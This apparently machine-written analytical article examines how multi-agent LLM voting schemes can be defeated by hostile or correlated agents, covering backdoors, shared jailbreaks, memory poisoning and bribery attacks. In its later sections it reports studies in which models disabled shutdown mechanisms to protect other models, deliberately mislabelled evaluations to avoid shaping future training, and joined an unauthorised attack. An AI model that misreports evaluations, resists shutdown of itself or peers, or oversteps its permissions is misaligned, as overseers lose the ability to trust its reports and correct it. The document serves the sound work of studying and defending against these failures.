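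If a filter relies on agents to abstain voluntarily, a hostile agent can defeat it by voting anyway. If the designer instead decides who may vote, the hostile agent can answer the practice questions correctly and then lie in the actual vote.

Abstention by honest agents can make an attacker's task harder or easier. If all 50 agents in the example vote, right answers lead by five votes on average. With the filter, the average lead is about twelve, so an attacker needs more votes to cancel it. But if an agent with p = 0.6 abstains out of caution, the average lead falls by 0.2 votes. A designer who expects attackers should therefore discourage abstention by agents that do better than guessing.

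### Rewarding truthful answers

Other methods try to give voters a reason to be honest. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each voter for an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer. Voters earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the voters predicted. The points for an answer are

$$\log\frac{\text{share of voters who gave this answer}}{\text{share the voters predicted}}$$

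where the predicted share is a geometric mean of the individual predictions. For example, suppose reviewers predict that 60% of them will vote "bug" and 40% "no bug", but 70% vote "bug". Each "bug" vote then earns log(0.7/0.6), or about 0.15 points, and each "no bug" vote loses about 0.29.

A reviewer whose test failed has some evidence that other reviewers' tests failed too. She should therefore expect "bug" to be more common than reviewers in general predict, so voting "bug" gives her the higher expected score. Under the scheme's assumptions, honest answers are an equilibrium even if nobody learns which answer was right.

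In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested whether these scores help to combine the answers of four language models on 871 code-review questions. Every version of the method was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. However, the scores better indicated how likely the group was to be right, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 21–32%.

Liu says accuracy fell because the models share training data and aren't strategic agents. Ai and colleagues' results suggest that the method might do worse than majority voting even if the models' errors were independent. They studied a related rule, which chooses the answer whose share of votes most exceeds its predicted share. Its inventors designed it for crowds in which most people are wrong and a minority knows better. When most voters are competent, the right answer is usually expected to be popular,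 so subtracting the predicted shares removes part of its lead. In one of Ai and colleagues' examples, two agents are always right and two guess between two options. Majority voting is right seven times out of eight, and the other rule six.

The predictions give a hostile voter a second way to influence the result. Suppose eleven reviewers vote eight to three for "bug", and they predicted on average that 29% would vote "no bug". The actual share is 27%, so "bug" is more popular than predicted and wins. If one hostile reviewer among the three predicts 0% instead of 29%, the average prediction falls to 26% and "no bug" wins. The hostile reviewer loses points for its bad prediction, but that may not deter an agent trying to make the group wrong.

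### Deposits, fines and bribes

An agent may not care about money, but its owner probably does, so a group can require each owner to pay a deposit, which the owner loses if the agent's vote turns out to be wrong. How well this works depends heavily on how accurate the honest agents are.

Suppose one owner controls three of eleven agents and knows the right answer, and the eight honest agents have p = 0.6. The group decides wrongly 5% of the time if the three vote honestly and 68% of the time if they lie. If a wrong decision is worth $10,000 to the owner, lying gains the owner about $6,300 on average. If the group later checks one decision in ten and agents that voted wrongly lose their deposits, each deposit must be above about $21,000 to make lying unprofitable. But honest agents are wrong 40% of the time, so their owners would lose about $850 per agent per question on average and would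 need to be paid at least that much to take part.

With p = 0.9, lying rarely changes the result, so a deposit of about $1,300 is enough, and honest owners lose about $13 per question. Fines therefore cost the least in groups that already resist attackers well.

If nobody can check the decisions later, the group might instead pay agents for voting with the majority. An outsider can exploit this with a conditional bribe. Suppose each agent in a group of eleven earns $10 if it votes with the majority and nothing otherwise. The outsider promises $11 to any agent that votes for the wrong answer and is outvoted. A vote for the wrong answer now earns $10 if that answer wins and $11 if it loses, while a vote for the right answer still earns $10 or nothing. Voting for the wrong answer therefore never pays less, and usually pays more. If all eleven agents vote for it, none is outvoted and the outsider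 pays nothing.

Blockchain researchers call this a "p + epsilon" attack. The outsider must convince agents that it could pay and be able to verify how they voted. Secret ballots make verification harder, but then the group can't fine or reward individual agents unless someone it trusts can see how each one voted.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Extra information it uses | Evidence | How a hostile agent can defeat it |
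|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence weighting | Stated confidence or activations | One lying agent cut strong agents' accuracy from 81% to 50% | Claim full confidence |
| Separate evaluators and a geometric median | Evaluators' scores | On one question, eight honest evaluators withstood six hostile ones | Get hostile evaluators to back a plausible wrong answer |
| Scoring by receivers, with trimming | Each agent's ratings of the others | With one lying agent, strong agents fell from 81% to 78% | Write a convincing wrong answer |
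| Weights from earlier answers | Agreement on earlier questions | 0.5 to 1.5 points better than majority voting, without hostile agents | Build a good record, then lie |
| Abstention | Results on practice questions | Large gains in simulations, without hostile agents | Vote regardless |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | Predictions of others' answers | About one point worse than majority voting | Make false predictions |
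| Deposits and fines | Money at risk and later checks | Only the calculations above | Lie when the gain exceeds the expected fine, or bribe others |

Of these methods, scoring by receivers has the best evidence of working against hostile agents, though only against unsophisticated ones. A designer should compare any of these methods with a plain vote taken before the agents see each other's answers, because such a vote is cheaper and was more accurate in the test with GPT-5.6 Sol.

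Asking for evidence that the group can check may be better still. If a vote for "bug" has to include an input that crashes the program, anyone can run that input, so one honest reviewer who finds one can settle the question however many others vote "no bug". But a reviewer who finds no bug usually has no comparable proof that the program is sound.

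## What happens when one cause corrupts many agents at once?

Every limit so far takes f, the number of faulty or hostile agents, as given. Agreement without a trusted counter requires at least 3f + 1 members, and a large majority vote can outweigh a hostile share below 1 − 1/(2p). To apply either result, a designer has to estimate f, and an estimate based on how often a single agent goes wrong can be much too low if the agents share a weakness.

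### Ten agents that tolerate three faults

Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of being compromised, meaning that it stops following the agreed procedure, and the procedure tolerates up to three compromised agents. If the agents are compromised independently, the number compromised exceeds that limit about 0.1% of the time. If a single cause compromises all ten at once with probability 5%, the number exceeds the limit 5% of the time, about fifty times as often. Testing one agent can't distinguish these cases, because each agent is compromised 5% of the time in both.

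Real groups probably fall somewhere in between. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, borrow a method from reliability engineering that splits each agent's failures into a shared part and an independent part. If each agent fails with probability θ and a fraction γ of that comes from a shared cause, the shared cause strikes with probability c, and otherwise each agent fails independently with probability q:

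$$c = \gamma\theta, \qquad q = \frac{\theta - c}{1 - c}$$

With θ = 5%, the number of faults exceeds the tolerated number this often:

| Share of each agent's risk that is common to all | 10 agents, 3 faults tolerated | 31 agents, 10 faults tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | about 1 in 6 million |
| 10% | 0.57% | 0.50% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Even if only a tenth of the risk is shared, the group of ten fails more than five times as often as it would with independent faults. Tripling the group then barely helps, because extra agents protect only against independent faults.

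A shared cause limits accuracy even when a trusted counter tallies the votes. If it makes every agent vote for the wrong answer 5% of the time, no group can be right more than 95% of the time, however large it is and however accurate its members otherwise are. The failure would also be hard to notice, since all the agents would agree.

### Flaws from training

Every copy of a model has the same flaws from its training. Some may be deliberate, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Ten copies that see the trigger could all misbehave at once, even after years of perfect records.

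The best measurement of copies failing together concerns ordinary failures. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had one agent hand its work to another and used a program to check whether each had kept to fixed rules. When both agents were copies of Mistral Small, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one did. If they failed equally often, each failed in about 95% of the cases where the other did. Two independent agents that each fail 5% of the time would both fail on less than 3% of the tasks where at least one does.

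Some of this link may come from the handoff, since the second agent depends on what the first passes on. But using a different model for one of the agents weakened the link significantly, so sharing a model seems to be part of the cause. The experiment doesn't show how often copies of the same model would fall for the same attack.

### One input that works on every copy

An attacker who finds a text that misleads one copy of a model can expect it to work on the others. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) noted that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, often work on different models too. The attacker may not have to send the text to each agent. If ten agents review the same program, they all read any instruction hidden in its comments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in groups of agents, notes that a shared prompt,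 a shared search tool or a poisoned source can link agents' behaviour without any collusion.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, measured how a single sentence affected three models that were judging whether responses were safe. The responses stayed the same, but some versions of the judges' instructions mentioned what would happen to the model that wrote them. On subtly harmful responses from one set of tests, telling the judges that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users lowered the share they called unsafe:

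| Judge | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 31.4% |

A vote among the three judges wouldn't cancel this bias, because they all lean the same way. They are less varied than they look, though, since the DeepSeek-R1 version is itself built on a Qwen model. Gupta and colleagues also overstate how consistent the effect is, because the 58 of 72 comparisons they count as lenient include cases where nothing changed, such as harmless refusals that a judge never called unsafe.

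The sentence wasn't an attack, but anyone who could edit the judges' shared instructions could add one like it. Reading the judges' reasoning might not reveal the problem, since a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of its 4,560 judgments.

### Corruption that spreads during a run

The number of compromised agents can also grow while the group is working. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that one compromised agent can use the trust between agents to compromise a whole network. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. An agent may send other agents a malicious instruction that they follow and pass on, or it may leave false information in shared memory.

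Suppose one of ten agents starts compromised and every compromised agent corrupts one more in each round of messages. Two are compromised after the first round and four after the second, which is more than the three the group can tolerate. Lamport and colleagues' procedure for withstanding three traitors takes four rounds, and by then all ten would be compromised. A designer therefore has to set f to the number of agents that might be compromised by the end of the run, so a slower procedure may need a higher f than a faster one.

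Researchers have measured individual steps in this process. Chu reports that MINJA, a 2025 attack, planted entries in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time using only queries. That rate doesn't measure how far an entry would spread through a group or how many votes it would change. A planted entry may also take effect much later, and Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions.

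### A common supplier

Agents with different instructions and owners may still get their model from the same supplier. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes rules for governing large groups of agents, assumes that model suppliers are honest but notes that a compromised one could corrupt every agent that uses its model at once. If those agents were supposed to check each other by repeating the same task, their errors would be almost perfectly correlated, so the repetition would add little.

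This is an argument, and nobody seems to have measured a real supplier compromise in a voting group. But a supplier can change many agents at once without bad intent. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication study discussed below, reports that the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and got different results from the ones they had published. The replicators suspect that Google had changed the model behind its interface but couldn't confirm it. A designer who tested ten agents before such a change would have to test them all again.

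The agents also share the program that counts their votes. Tunctürk and colleagues include its failures in their calculations because a counter that fails 5% of the time makes the group fail at least that often, no matter how many agents vote.

### Coordination without an attacker

Agents can also start working together against their instructions without an outsider compromising them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a test in July 2026 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, which gave them a common reason to cheat. The agents weren't voting, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, but more than half of those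 in contact joined the attack, and a majority vote can't overrule a group that large.

A more direct threat to voting is that models may misreport their evaluations of other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where doing the assigned task properly would get another model shut down. In some cases, the task was to score the other model's work, which was bad enough to fail. All eight models protected other models in some way without being told to, and their methods included deliberate errors in their answers.

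*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, 99.7% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism that would shut down a model it had worked well with. The study's highest rates, of up to 99%, should therefore not be read as rates of false scoring. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would get another model shut down. In a vote, an open refusal does less harm than a false report because the group knows the vote is missing.

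Kahn also mentions Google DeepMind research that found models' earlier attempts to save themselves depended largely on prompts that stressed how important their goal was. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told him that its prompts contained no such emphasis.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study with five models. It confirmed that they favour other models, and more so after cooperating well with them, but the size of the effect sometimes differed a lot from the original. The models were about equally protective of a human employee who would be fired for a low score, which suggests that they aren't showing loyalty to other AI systems in particular. Whatever the motive, if a group of reviewers all know that a bad verdict will get someone shut down or fired, they may all be too lenient.

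*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer figures for false reports. The researchers showed judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on moral grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The judges had to say whether Claude had complied, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers also told the judges that transcripts marked as non-compliant would be used to train future models not to behave that way.

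Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls. In their reasoning, the models sometimes identified the refusal correctly, then wrote that a truthful label would train away good behaviour. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the consequence, so that the label "compliant" would discourage such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

Even if these five judges made independent errors, a majority vote would give the wrong label about 93% of the time, compared with an average of 78% for a single judge. Each judge may be competent on other questions, so a designer who estimated p from ordinary tests would not expect this.

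Clearer instructions, which explicitly counted refusals made for ethical reasons as non-compliance, cut Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then usually gave no valid label. Designers can also avoid telling voters what their votes will be used for, but this may not be enough, because Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 27.8% of calls when the instructions didn't mention the consequence.

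### What a mixture of models would buy

Using models from different makers would have helped in that experiment. Four models from other companies gave the wrong label in only 1% to 14% of calls. A majority vote of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would be wrong about 10% of the time if their errors were independent. But Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that matter to Claude models in particular. Other makers' models might fail together on different questions.

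How much a mixture protects a group depends on how many agents each model runs. Suppose ten agents tolerate three faults, the designer divides them as evenly as possible between several models, and each model has an independent 5% chance of being compromised along with all its copies:

| Number of models | Largest number of agents on one model | More than three agents compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% |
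| 2 | 5 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% |

Using two models is riskier than using one, because compromising either one corrupts more agents than the group can tolerate. The failure is easier to notice, though, because the honest half of the agents could still disagree with the rest. The risk drops well below 5% only once no model runs more than three agents. Five models are slightly riskier than four because any two compromised models break the bound in both cases, and five models form more pairs. If the vote counter were trusted and honest agents were never wrong, three models would be enough to reduce the risk of a wrong majority to 0.7%.

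These figures assume that different models are compromised independently, which is optimistic. Tunctürk and colleagues note that different models often share instructions, sources and much of their training data. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, using a second model from a different company didn't weaken the link between failures significantly more than using another model from the same company. A second company would still protect the group against a compromised supplier, a case the experiment didn't test.

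A mixture may also have to include weaker models. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read hazard statements from web pages about nine chemicals, ten times for each chemical. On the seven chemicals with more than one statement, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70. Voting protected the group against its weakest model but didn't clearly beat the best one. If weaker models lower the honest agents' average accuracy, the group can outvote fewer attackers.

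It would be cheaper to keep one model and give each copy a different personality or set of principles. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* asked in 2024 whether this would make agents diverse enough. The copies might then make different ordinary mistakes, but they would still share the same backdoors and supplier.
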